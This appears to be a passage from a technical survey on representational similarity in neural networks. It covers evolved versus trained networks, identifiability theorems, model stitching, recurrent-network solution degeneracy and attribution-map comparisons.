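The hidden units of the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units represent the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's hidden units show a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and the two halves of the picture become symmetrical only in the output.

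For the weight-perturbation test, Kumar and colleagues changed one weight in small steps, kept all the others fixed and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. Most changes preserved the symmetry. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways with no obvious meaning and almost always broke the symmetry. The researchers picked examples that showed each network at its best, and also published the results for all the weights.

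They call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job. The left and right halves of the skull depend on separate computations, so changing one side does not produce a matching change in the other. It is entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. In a trained network that draws an apple, for example, adjusting one weight changed both the apple's size and its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

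The matrix G raises the possibility that the trained network has the same features as the evolved one, but mixed across its units. To test this, Kumar and colleagues re-expressed each layer in terms of its directions of largest variance, which made the trained network look only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the activations are rotated. The evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's still lost its structure. These results make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, but they don't exclude mixtures that also stretch some directions. Rescaling individual ReLU units could not explain the difference, because it affects how fast the picture changes with a weight but not which pictures appear.

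### Why the difference can matter later

Two networks with the same outputs may respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, show this with the absolute value function, |x|. They built one network by hand from two ReLU units, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained others on examples of the same function. In the hand-built network, a single weight can change the slope on both sides of zero.

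The networks were then trained further, but only on positive inputs, while the target slope went from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. A network that links its outputs for positive and negative inputs should end with the right values for negative inputs, even though it is no longer trained on them. The hand-built network stayed much closer to the right values than the trained ones did. Its advantage depended on changing the slope in small steps, and disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit the symmetry.

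The same happened with the Picbreeder images. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on one region of a picture, for instance to open the skull's mouth and close it again. The evolved networks preserved the rest of the picture much better than networks trained from scratch. When the researchers painted an X on one side of the skull instead, all the networks forgot a lot. Most of the target pictures came from changing one of the evolved networks' own weights, which might have given those networks an unfair advantage, but they also forgot less when an image-editing model had produced the targets.

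The evolved and trained networks also differed in size and structure, but a further experiment compared networks that started with the same function and differed only in their hidden layers. Lehman and Stanley added spare units to the evolved networks, with outgoing weights close to zero so that the pictures stayed the same. The more units they added, the more the networks forgot.

### How far the skull example reaches

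Unlike the retrained copies in the earlier sections, the two skull networks were produced by different procedures. The first grew its connections over time, guided by people's choices rather than a fixed target. The second had random starting weights, a fixed structure and a target from the first step. Kumar and colleagues show that very different hidden layers can produce the same picture, but not that changing only the random seed would produce such a difference. Two seeds might both produce fractured networks, and the study does not measure how similar those networks would be. Kumar and colleagues analyse only three pictures in depth, and they judge whether a hidden layer is orderly largely by looking at it.

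Gradient descent doesn't always produce such disorder. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly with an extra penalty. A second network compressed and reconstructed the hidden units' activations, and the penalty was the reconstruction error. The network trained this way drew nearly the same butterfly as one trained without the penalty, but its hidden units had visibly more regular patterns.

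Random starting weights may also make a difference. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) measured the share of random starts that led to a compositional solution, one that builds its output from reusable parts. This share depended on the architecture and peaked at a particular combination of settings. Runs with the same architecture could reach either a compositional or a non-compositional solution, so this is closer to a comparison of retrained models. The compositional solutions were also flatter, meaning that small changes to the weights raised the error less. This resembles the robustness to weight noise that links function and representation in Braun and colleagues' analysis.

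Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models may also be fractured and entangled. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they can't tell whether its arithmetic had become unified or it had merely learned more separate cases. Unlike the skull example, the GPT-3 example involves a fault that is visible in the outputs. They cite more direct evidence from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which other researchers found many narrow rules for particular positions instead of the general rules of the game. That study didn't compare the network with one that had the same outputs and a more unified representation.

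## CIFAR-10, MNIST and recurrent networks: similar performance, different representations

The two skull networks came from very different procedures. Most classifiers end in the same kind of final step. For these classifiers, a theorem shows that if two networks give exactly the same probabilities and one further condition holds, their last hidden layers can differ only by an invertible linear transformation. Real networks never match exactly, and close probabilities guarantee much less about how the hidden layers are related.

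### What equal probabilities imply

In its final step, a classifier compares the activations of the last hidden layer with one learned vector per class. The activations for input x are the input's embedding, h(x), and the vector for class y is the class's unembedding, w(y). One multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results to get the logit of the class, h(x) · w(y). The softmax rule then turns the logits into probabilities:

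P(y | x) = exp(h(x) · w(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · w(y′)),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. Suppose an image has the embedding (2, 1) and the unembeddings are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, −1) for fox. The logits are 2, 1 and −3, and the probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Language models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) use the same formula, with one class per token.

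Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof of the theorem. Divide the probability of class a by that of class b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is h(x) · (w(a) − w(b)). If a second network with embeddings h′ and unembeddings w′ gives the same probabilities, it also gives the same ratios, so for every input

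h′(x) · (w′(a) − w′(b)) = h(x) · (w(a) − w(b)).

If the embeddings have M entries, M pairs of classes give M linear equations. When these equations are independent, solving them for h′(x) gives h′(x) = A · h(x), where A is the same invertible matrix for every input. This property is called linear identifiability.

The equations are independent only if the differences between unembeddings point in M independent directions. This diversity condition requires at least M + 1 classes. It rules out the previous section's example of a spare unit with an outgoing weight of zero, as well as many ordinary image classifiers. A standard ResNet18 has 512 units in its last hidden layer, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so equal probabilities would fix at most nine directions of the embedding and leave the rest free. A language model has many more tokens than units in its last hidden layer, so it can satisfy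 the condition.

The theorem does not constrain earlier layers, which can differ completely, and so can the number of layers. The last hidden layer can vary about as much as the matrix G allowed in the linear networks.

Roeder and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on limited data come close to this ideal. In a simulation that met all the conditions, with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the average canonical correlation between two networks rose during training until their embeddings were nearly linear transformations of each other. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top part of an image with its bottom part. Similarity increased with the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

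Finally, they compared the four released sizes of the language model GPT-2. The last hidden layers were much more similar across models than three earlier layers were, as the theorem would suggest. But the four models have embeddings of different lengths and don't give the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Why nearly equal probabilities are not enough

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks with nearly equal probabilities need not have nearly equivalent embeddings, if one measures the closeness of the probabilities by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs.

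For example, a network could have two-dimensional embeddings and five classes, A to E. It places all inputs of a class at one point, and the five points are equally spaced around a circle in the order A, B, C, D, E. Each class's unembedding points in the same direction as its inputs' embeddings. A second network is the same except that the order is A, D, B, E, C, so no two classes are neighbours in both networks.

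Both networks always predict the same class, so churn is zero. They differ in how they divide the remaining probability. For an input of class A, the first network favours B and E among the other classes, and the second favours C and D. Now lengthen all the unembedding vectors. The predicted class takes nearly all the probability in both networks, so there is less left to disagree about. With embeddings of length 1 and equally common classes, the figures are:

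| Length of the unembeddings | Probability of the predicted class | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.00004 | 0 |

The KL divergence can get arbitrarily close to zero while the order of the classes around the circle stays the same. No linear transformation turns one order into the other, and no weighted sum of the first network's two units correlates with any weighted sum of the second's.

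The 2025 construction also permutes the classes' embedding clusters and lengthens the unembeddings. In its numerical version, the KL divergence fell from 0.887 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation, which would be 1 if the probabilities were exactly equal, only rose from 0.0006 to 0.0010.

The order of the classes can matter if someone uses the embeddings for another purpose. Suppose A and B are animals and the other three classes are vehicles. A straight line separates the animals from the vehicles in the first network, but not in the second, where D lies between A and B. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, would therefore find the concept "animal" only in the first network.

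### Distances that do constrain the embeddings

The KL divergence does not capture the difference because it weights each logarithm, ln(p/q), by the probability p. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.000001, the logarithms differ by almost 7, but this has little effect on the KL divergence. The linear relation in the theorem depends on these logarithms.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that measures, roughly, how much the gap between two models' log-probabilities for the same label varies across inputs. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' M-dimensional embeddings, after a suitable linear transformation of each, is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. For two-dimensional embeddings, a distance of 0.01 limits the dissimilarity to 0.04. With 512 dimensions, the distance must be below about 0.001 for the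 bound to be less than 1, the maximum dissimilarity.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the logit distance. This is the root mean squared distance between the two models' logit vectors, after shifting each vector to average zero. A small logit distance guarantees a high average canonical correlation if the logits vary enough in every direction of the embedding space. In the circle example, the logit distance grows from about 11 to about 45 as the length of the unembeddings increases from 5 to 20, while the KL divergence shrinks.

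The KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model ever gives a class a probability below some τ, where τ is less than 1/3:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 · (ln τ)² / τ) · KL divergence.

This is rarely useful in practice. In a language model with 100,000 tokens, at least one token has a probability of 0.00001 or less, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 53 million. The 2026 paper also proves that the dependence on τ can't be improved much.

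This matters for distillation, which usually trains a new network (the student) to minimise the KL divergence between its probabilities and those of an older one (the teacher). Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues compared students trained this way with students trained to minimise a version of the logit distance, using synthetic data and two image datasets. The logit-trained students had embeddings more like their teacher's. On SUB, an image dataset with labelled attributes, linear probes recovered the teacher's concepts much better from the logit-trained student than from the KL-trained one, where probe accuracy was extremely low. A company that replaces a model with a distilled copy could therefore keep most predictions but break a tool that reads concepts from the old model's activations.

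### Two CIFAR-10 networks with the same loss

The permuted clusters were constructed, so they don't show that training produces such pairs. To see what training does produce, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, so the embeddings can be plotted and CIFAR-10 has more than enough classes for the diversity condition.

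Two of these networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. In plots of the embeddings, each class forms a cluster, but the position of the truck cluster relative to the others differs between the two networks.

The two networks match in loss but not in their predicted probabilities, so they are not an example of nearly equal predictions with different embeddings. The KL divergence between them was about 1.13, larger than the 0.887 at the start of the construction above.

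The loss is the average of −ln(probability of the true label), so it doesn't depend on how a network divides the remaining probability among the other labels. Suppose an image's true label is cat. One network gives cat 0.3, dog 0.6 and fox 0.1, and another gives cat 0.3, dog 0.1 and fox 0.6. Both have a loss of 1.20 on this image, but the KL divergence between them is 0.90, and they predict different labels. Two networks can also reach the same average loss by doing well on different images. Nielsen et al. (2024) had already warned in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* that similar, near-optimal losses don't guarantee similar representations.

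The CIFAR-10 pair is therefore evidence that similar performance doesn't imply similar representations, but it doesn't test whether trained networks with nearly equal probabilities have different representations. The pair is also unusual because its embeddings are two-dimensional. With ten clusters in a plane, each has only a few neighbours, and training may settle on an arrangement by chance. With more dimensions, a network can place every cluster at a similar distance from all the others, so there are fewer arrangements for training to settle on.

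Larger networks seem to agree more. In experiments on synthetic data with 20 seeds and widths from 16 to 256 units, wider networks were closer to each other in log-probability distance and had more similar embeddings. This agrees with the effect of width that Roeder and colleagues found. Results like these suggest that training large networks often avoids the worst cases that the KL divergence permits, such as the counterexample.

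### Training history on MNIST

Kwok and colleagues found that a tiny disturbance early in training can cause two copies of a network to reach different solutions. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) made a much larger early change and tested whether long training on the same data removed its effects.

The study trains pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, and both networks in a pair start from the same weights. One trains for ten passes on the digits 0–4 and then ten on 5–9, while the other trains on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then train on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. Without this last phase, the networks would differ simply because each had partly forgotten the digits it learned first.

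Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks had at least 97% test accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 training steps of the shared phase. To measure how much the representations in a pair differed, Mutlu averaged the CKA scores of the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer and subtracted the result from 1. Among the matched pairs, this difference averaged 0.139, and churn was 3.06%.

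Further training didn't make the representations more similar. In a separate experiment with five pairs of networks, the difference was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000 steps (128 passes through the data). With only five pairs, the increase could be due to chance. By 50,000 steps, the networks may also have fitted the training images so well that little error remained to change their weights.

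Mutlu ran two control experiments to narrow down the cause. The first tested whether the networks differ because they initially learned different sets of digits. It used all ten digits in both early phases, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, and the CKA difference among the matched pairs was 0.162. The second tested whether ReLU preserves traces of the early phases, since a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every image gets no gradient and stops learning. With LeakyReLU, which gives such units a small gradient, the CKA difference after 50,000 steps fell from 0.155 to 0.115 and churn fell from 2.56% to 1.44%. The CKA difference fell in all five pairs, but the sample is too small to establish the cause.

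Mutlu also froze the networks after 10,000 steps of the shared phase and trained linear probes to predict the digit from the fully connected layer. The table shows the difference in average accuracy between the two groups of probes.

| Labelled examples per digit | Difference in probe accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

With ample labels, the probes did almost equally well on both networks. This is unsurprising, because each network's final layer classifies digits with more than 98% accuracy from the same activations the probes use. A probe for something the networks weren't trained to predict, such as the slant of the handwriting, would be a harder test of whether they encode the same features.

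The study did not compare pairs of networks that differ only in their random seed. Such pairs could easily have a similar CKA difference, and then the order of the early phases would be just one of many ways to make two networks diverge. Part of the 0.139 difference may also come from trivial rescaling, which can lower CKA.

The churn figures are puzzling because they would require the two networks in a pair to share almost none of their mistakes, even though some MNIST digits are hard for any network to read. After 10,000 steps, the average error rates of the two groups were 1.40% and 1.52%, so churn could be at most their sum, 2.92%, and the measured churn was 2.74%. Churn in Summers and Dinneen's MNIST runs was at most 0.56%. The result from this small, single-author study needs replication before anyone relies on it.

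### Recurrent networks: measuring the variety of solutions

Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry information forward in their hidden activations. Neuroscientists train them on the same tasks they give to animals, then study the trained networks for ideas about how a brain might solve those tasks. Studying only one network can be misleading if a different random seed would have produced a different mechanism.

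*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a wide variety of solutions for each task, which fell into a handful of types. Some differences were visible in the networks' activity, and others appeared only when the researchers tested the networks outside the range of their training. In a network with two units, the researchers could trace the type of solution back to the starting weights.

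Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined what makes the solutions more or less varied, a property they call solution degeneracy. They trained 3,400 networks, with 50 random starts for each condition, on four tasks:

- In the flip-flop task, the network remembers the last non-zero signal on each of several channels.
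- In delayed discrimination, it sees two pulses separated by a delay and reports which was stronger.
- In sine wave generation, it produces a wave of a requested frequency.
- In path integration, it keeps track of a position from speeds and directions.

Each network computes its new hidden activations as

h_t = tanh(W_h · h_(t−1) + W_x · x_t + b),

where x_t is the input at step t, W_h and W_x are learned weights, b is a learned offset, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Training stopped shortly after the average squared error fell below a fixed threshold for the task.

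For these tasks, unlike in the CIFAR-10 example, a low error also means similar outputs. The flip-flop task had a mean squared error threshold of 0.001, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.03. The outputs of two networks at the threshold can therefore differ by at most about 0.06 in root mean square on the training data, where the targets are −1 and 1. This makes the recurrent networks better evidence that different internal processes can produce nearly the same outputs.

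The researchers measured how much the networks differed at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the delay or the whole trial and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis, which fits a linear rule that predicts a network's next activations from its recent ones, then compares two networks' rules after the rotation or reflection that best aligns them. For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

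| What increases | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Number of units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Pressure towards sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The researchers made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. Fewer ways of using the hidden activations can solve a harder task, so the networks' dynamics become more alike. Simple tasks allow more varied solutions, so results from small demonstration tasks should be read with caution.

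Feature learning is how much a network's internal features change during training. A network with weak feature learning relies mostly on its initial random features, so its dynamics depend on the seed even though its weights hardly change. Networks with strong feature learning tend to develop similar features for the task, but their weights change more and end up further apart. The distance between two networks' weights is therefore a poor guide to whether they work differently.

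Strong feature learning also made errors on longer sequences vary more between networks, even though their dynamics on the training task had become more alike. Similar internal dynamics on familiar inputs therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the greater variation.

Making a network wider usually weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike. The researchers attributed the greater similarity to width only after scaling the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning constant.

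Huang and colleagues also used a version of canonical correlation analysis to compare the networks' hidden activations, and the four factors affected this score differently from how they affected the dynamics. "More alike" in the table therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the networks' representations would have a higher CKA or canonical correlation. The behavioural measure is also less detailed than churn, because two networks can have the same average error on longer sequences but make their errors at different moments.

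In a post about the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that researchers looking for a common mechanism could use larger networks, harder tasks or regularisation. They suggest smaller networks or weaker feature learning for modelling differences between individual animals.

Even a large set of seeds may miss some of the possible solutions, because standard training favours certain ones. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find others by training networks one after another and penalising each new network if its activity is linearly predictable from that of the earlier ones. The new networks still solved the tasks, but they stored information in patterns of activity that changed over time, whereas standard solutions often use stable patterns. They sometimes did better than the standard solutions on difficult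 tests unlike the training data.

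## Stitched networks: the evidence that retrained models share features

The last two sections described networks with similar outputs but different hidden layers. Other experiments suggest that retrained networks learn mostly the same features, and that much of the apparent difference comes from how each network spreads these features over its units.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different starting weights. The architecture was close to AlexNet, an influential early image network, and all four accuracies were between 58.6% and 58.9%. For each unit in one network, they searched the same layer of another network for the unit whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

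Some units had an almost perfect counterpart, with a correlation near 1, but for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks share a core set of features, while some rarer features appear in one network but not another. The table shows how these correlations varied across the five convolutional layers.

| Layer | Units without a match above 0.5 | Lowest error when predicting units from the other network |
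|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.44 |

A network can encode a feature without giving it a unit of its own, so the later layers may be more closely related than they look in the middle column, where they seem almost unrelated. For example, one network might use six units to represent faces and another five. Both sets could cover the same range of faces, but the sixth unit would have no good match.

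To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero. Fairly accurate predictions needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, but predictions for later layers were poor. The researchers could not tell whether the later features were unique to each network or whether the method had failed to find good weights.

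*Measured or Real?* (2026) provides stronger evidence of shared features, though on the easier CIFAR-10 dataset. Units in the same position in two retrained networks had an average correlation of 0.005, as expected if each seed orders the features arbitrarily. After one network's activations were rotated to best match the other's, the average correlation was 0.902. The rotated features therefore account for roughly four fifths of the variation in the other network's features.

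### How stitching works

Correlations don't show whether one network could make use of another's features. Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests this directly:

1. Train networks A and B, then freeze their weights.
2. Cut both at a chosen layer. Keep A's layers before the cut and B's layers after it.
3. Put a small trainable layer, the stitch, between the two halves.
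4. Train only the stitch.
5. Measure the test error of the combined network and subtract B's own error.

The result is the stitching penalty:

penalty = error(early layers of A → stitch → later layers of B) − error(B).

If B has an error rate of 5% and the combined network 6%, the penalty is one percentage point. The stitch has to be simple, or it could learn the task itself. For convolutional networks, it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which replaces the activations at each position in the image with weighted sums of the activations at the same position. It can reorder, rotate and rescale features, but it can't combine information from different parts of the image.

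*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) used stitching to decide between two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network learns its own features, which are incompatible with those of other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, successful networks learn roughly the same features, and better networks learn better versions of them.

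| How A differs from B | Dataset | Result of stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | CIFAR-10 | Penalty of at most about 3 points |
| Training without labels, except for a final linear classifier | ImageNet | Penalty of at most about 5 points |
| Labels that say only "animal" or "object" | CIFAR-10 | First half of A's layers about as good as B's |
| More training images, more units or longer training | CIFAR-10 | Lower error than B alone |

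The result for different seeds held for ResNets of several widths and depths, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It also held when the two networks were trained on separate sets of images. When A was untrained, the penalty was high, especially in later layers, so the stitch alone does not explain the low penalty between trained networks.

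The last row is the strongest evidence for shared features. When the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images replaced those of a network trained on 10,000, the combination outperformed the weaker network. The weaker network's later layers could therefore use the features that the better network had learned.

Stitching can also succeed where CKA is low. In a CIFAR-10 comparison of networks trained with and without labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. A stitch can discard activations that B's later layers don't depend on, whereas CKA counts them all. Bansal and colleagues regard this as an advantage, but it also means that a low penalty doesn't show how much else the two networks encode, or which parts of it A uses for its own predictions.

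### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks known to rely on different information. They trained one network to recognise MNIST digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers, using images in which both the digit and the background colour indicated the label. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

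Some information about the digits may have passed through the colour network. To rule this out, the researchers stitched the colour network to one trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch on patches of colour without digits. The stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

They also replaced A with random numbers, drawing one random list for each class and adding noise to it to create thousands of artificial "activations". A stitch connected these to the digit network with no loss of accuracy. With an ImageNet network, accuracy was below 5% at the first two cut points but 97% to 100% at the later ones.

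Smith and colleagues think this works largely because the activations form well-separated clusters. If a layer has at least ten units and the centres of ten clusters point in independent directions, some linear map sends those centres to any ten chosen points. The stitch can therefore move each cluster to a place where B's later layers output the required label, whatever the cluster originally represented. In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself so that it labelled every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9, and so on. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the artificial clusters overlap.

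These experiments show that stitching could miss a difference in learned features, but they do not show that two seeds lead to different features. The problem is worst in late layers, where a trained network has already separated the classes. Successful stitching in early layers is harder to explain by clustering, at least for photographs, but untrained networks also do less badly there, so it is weaker evidence of what the networks have learned.

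### Better ways to train the stitch

Part of the problem comes from training the stitch to produce the right labels. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes this approach, task loss matching, from direct matching, which makes the stitch's output as close as possible to B's own activations for the same image.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared the two on ten ResNets and ten vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Within one network, a sensible measure should rate a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer. Between two retrained networks, it should give the highest similarity to layers in the same position. The table shows how often each measure did so.

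| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Retrained network, ResNet | Retrained network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching (accuracy) | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching (distance between activations) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task loss matching may sometimes fail because several layers can be stitched with almost no loss, so chance decides which one scores highest. In that case, a low penalty can't show that two networks have the same features at a particular layer. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to the stitch producing activations that are unlike any B normally receives but happen to lead to the right label.

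Direct matching alone does not solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, report that it too can make networks with different cues look similar. They say that ordinary stitching tests only forward compatibility, which means that B's later layers can work with A's activations. Their alternative also tests whether images that are indistinguishable to A are equivalent for B:

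1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's activations at the cut are nearly the same as for x. Call the result x′.
2. Train the stitch on these new images, using B's own response to x′ as the target.
3. Test the combined network on ordinary images.

Suppose A recognises cats by a coloured pixel added to every cat picture, while B relies on shapes. Then x′ needs to contain little more than that pixel, and B may label it a truck. The stitch learns the wrong connection and does badly on ordinary images. If A and B instead respond to the same features, B responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch learns the right connection.

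Athanasiadis and colleagues tested four versions of A against one CIFAR-10 network B: B itself, a network retrained with another seed, a network that had learned most of its features without labels, and a network that relied on added pixels. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with B when the cut was in a late layer. With the new method, agreement fell more steeply from each version to the next, dropping to chance for the pixel network. The retrained network was therefore less compatible with B than B itself was, but more compatible than the other two.

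One weakness of this method is that the images x′ start as noise and need not look like photographs, so two networks could use the same features on real photographs and still respond differently to x′. To check that x′ preserved what A encodes, the researchers trained a stitch with the true labels. It worked about as well as on ordinary images, but this check does not involve B's response. They also found that networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels were more compatible with each other than ordinary networks were. Some of the difference between ordinary networks trained from different seeds may therefore concern unusual inputs more than the features that matter in a typical photograph.

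### Similar representations and similar use

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain why stitching and direct comparisons of hidden layers can disagree. They define two representations as similar if each can be reconstructed from the other, and as functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the labels that the other does. Both definitions include only information that a stitch of the permitted kind can extract.

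The first kind of similarity implies the second, because if a stitch can turn A's activations into B's without loss, B's later layers can use the result just as they would use their own activations. But the second kind can occur without the first. Suppose two layers both encode whether an image shows a cat, but one also encodes the background and the other the lighting. Either layer is enough to label the image, but neither can be reconstructed from the other.

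Researchers also have to stitch in both directions. An early layer's activations always contain enough information to calculate the next layer's, because the network itself calculates them that way, but the next layer may have lost information that no stitch can recover. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry with width. Replacing a narrow network's early layers with those of a wide network improved it, but the reverse swap did not improve the wide network.

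Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. When a stitch could reproduce nearly all the variance of the other layer's activations, the combined network almost always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs kept this much accuracy even when the stitch reproduced little of the variance. The pairs include different layers and architectures, so they don't show how often this happens between networks that differ only in their random seed. The theorem requires a lossless reconstruction, so a stitch that reproduces 99% of the variance could still lose a feature that varies little but decides the label.

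On CIFAR-100, stitched networks nearly always kept at least as much of their accuracy when choosing among 20 broad groups as when choosing among all 100 classes. A successful stitch is therefore weaker evidence of shared features when the task has few classes.

### Whether larger models converge more

If better networks learn better versions of the same features, more capable models should be more alike. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which also predicts that image models and text models become more alike.

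*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. CKA rises with the ratio of units to inputs, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best score across all pairs of layers. Larger models have more layers and therefore more pairs, which raises the best score by chance.

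To correct for both effects, they shuffled the inputs of one model many times, so that its activations no longer belonged to the same inputs as the other model's, and recalculated the best score each time. They took the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed as the new zero:

corrected score = (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative.

The correction turns a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 into 0.17. Across 204 pairs, each with a vision model and a language model, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A different measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, kept a correlation of about 0.85.

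Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the emphasis on neighbours in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They linked all the inputs into one tree with the shortest possible total length, and found that more capable models agreed more on which links the tree contains. But when they scored shared links by how closely their lengths matched, with a 1% difference cutting a link's score by almost two thirds, only about 6% of the agreement remained, and the trend with capability weakened. Comparing the distances between neighbours gave nearly the same result. More capable models thus seem to agree more about which inputs belong together, but much less about how far apart they are.

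All these comparisons are between different models, so the finding that wider retrained networks have more similar embeddings is more relevant to churn. But size is only one influence on similarity. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses linear networks with identical architectures that learn from separate samples of the same data. The similarity of their hidden layers depends on how noisy the data are and does not rise steadily with the number of training examples.

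## Attribution maps: the same predicted class from different input features

An attribution map scores how much each part of an input counted towards a network's prediction. Researchers can compare networks using these maps, instead of comparing their hidden layers with stitching or CKA.

### Gradients, occlusion and top-k overlap

The simplest maps use the gradient of a class's score with respect to the input, which is how fast the score changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Occlusion makes a larger change, covering a patch of an image or replacing one feature in a table with a neutral value, and records how far the predicted class's score falls.

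Suppose two runs approve the same loan application. The table shows how far each run's probability of approval falls when occlusion removes a feature.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Existing debt | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Loan size | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Years in job | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Savings | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two maps have in common:

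top-k overlap = (number of features in both top-k sets) / k.

For k = 3, the sets are income, debt and loan size in run 1, and debt, age and income in run 2. They share two features, so the overlap is 0.67. For k = 1, it is zero.

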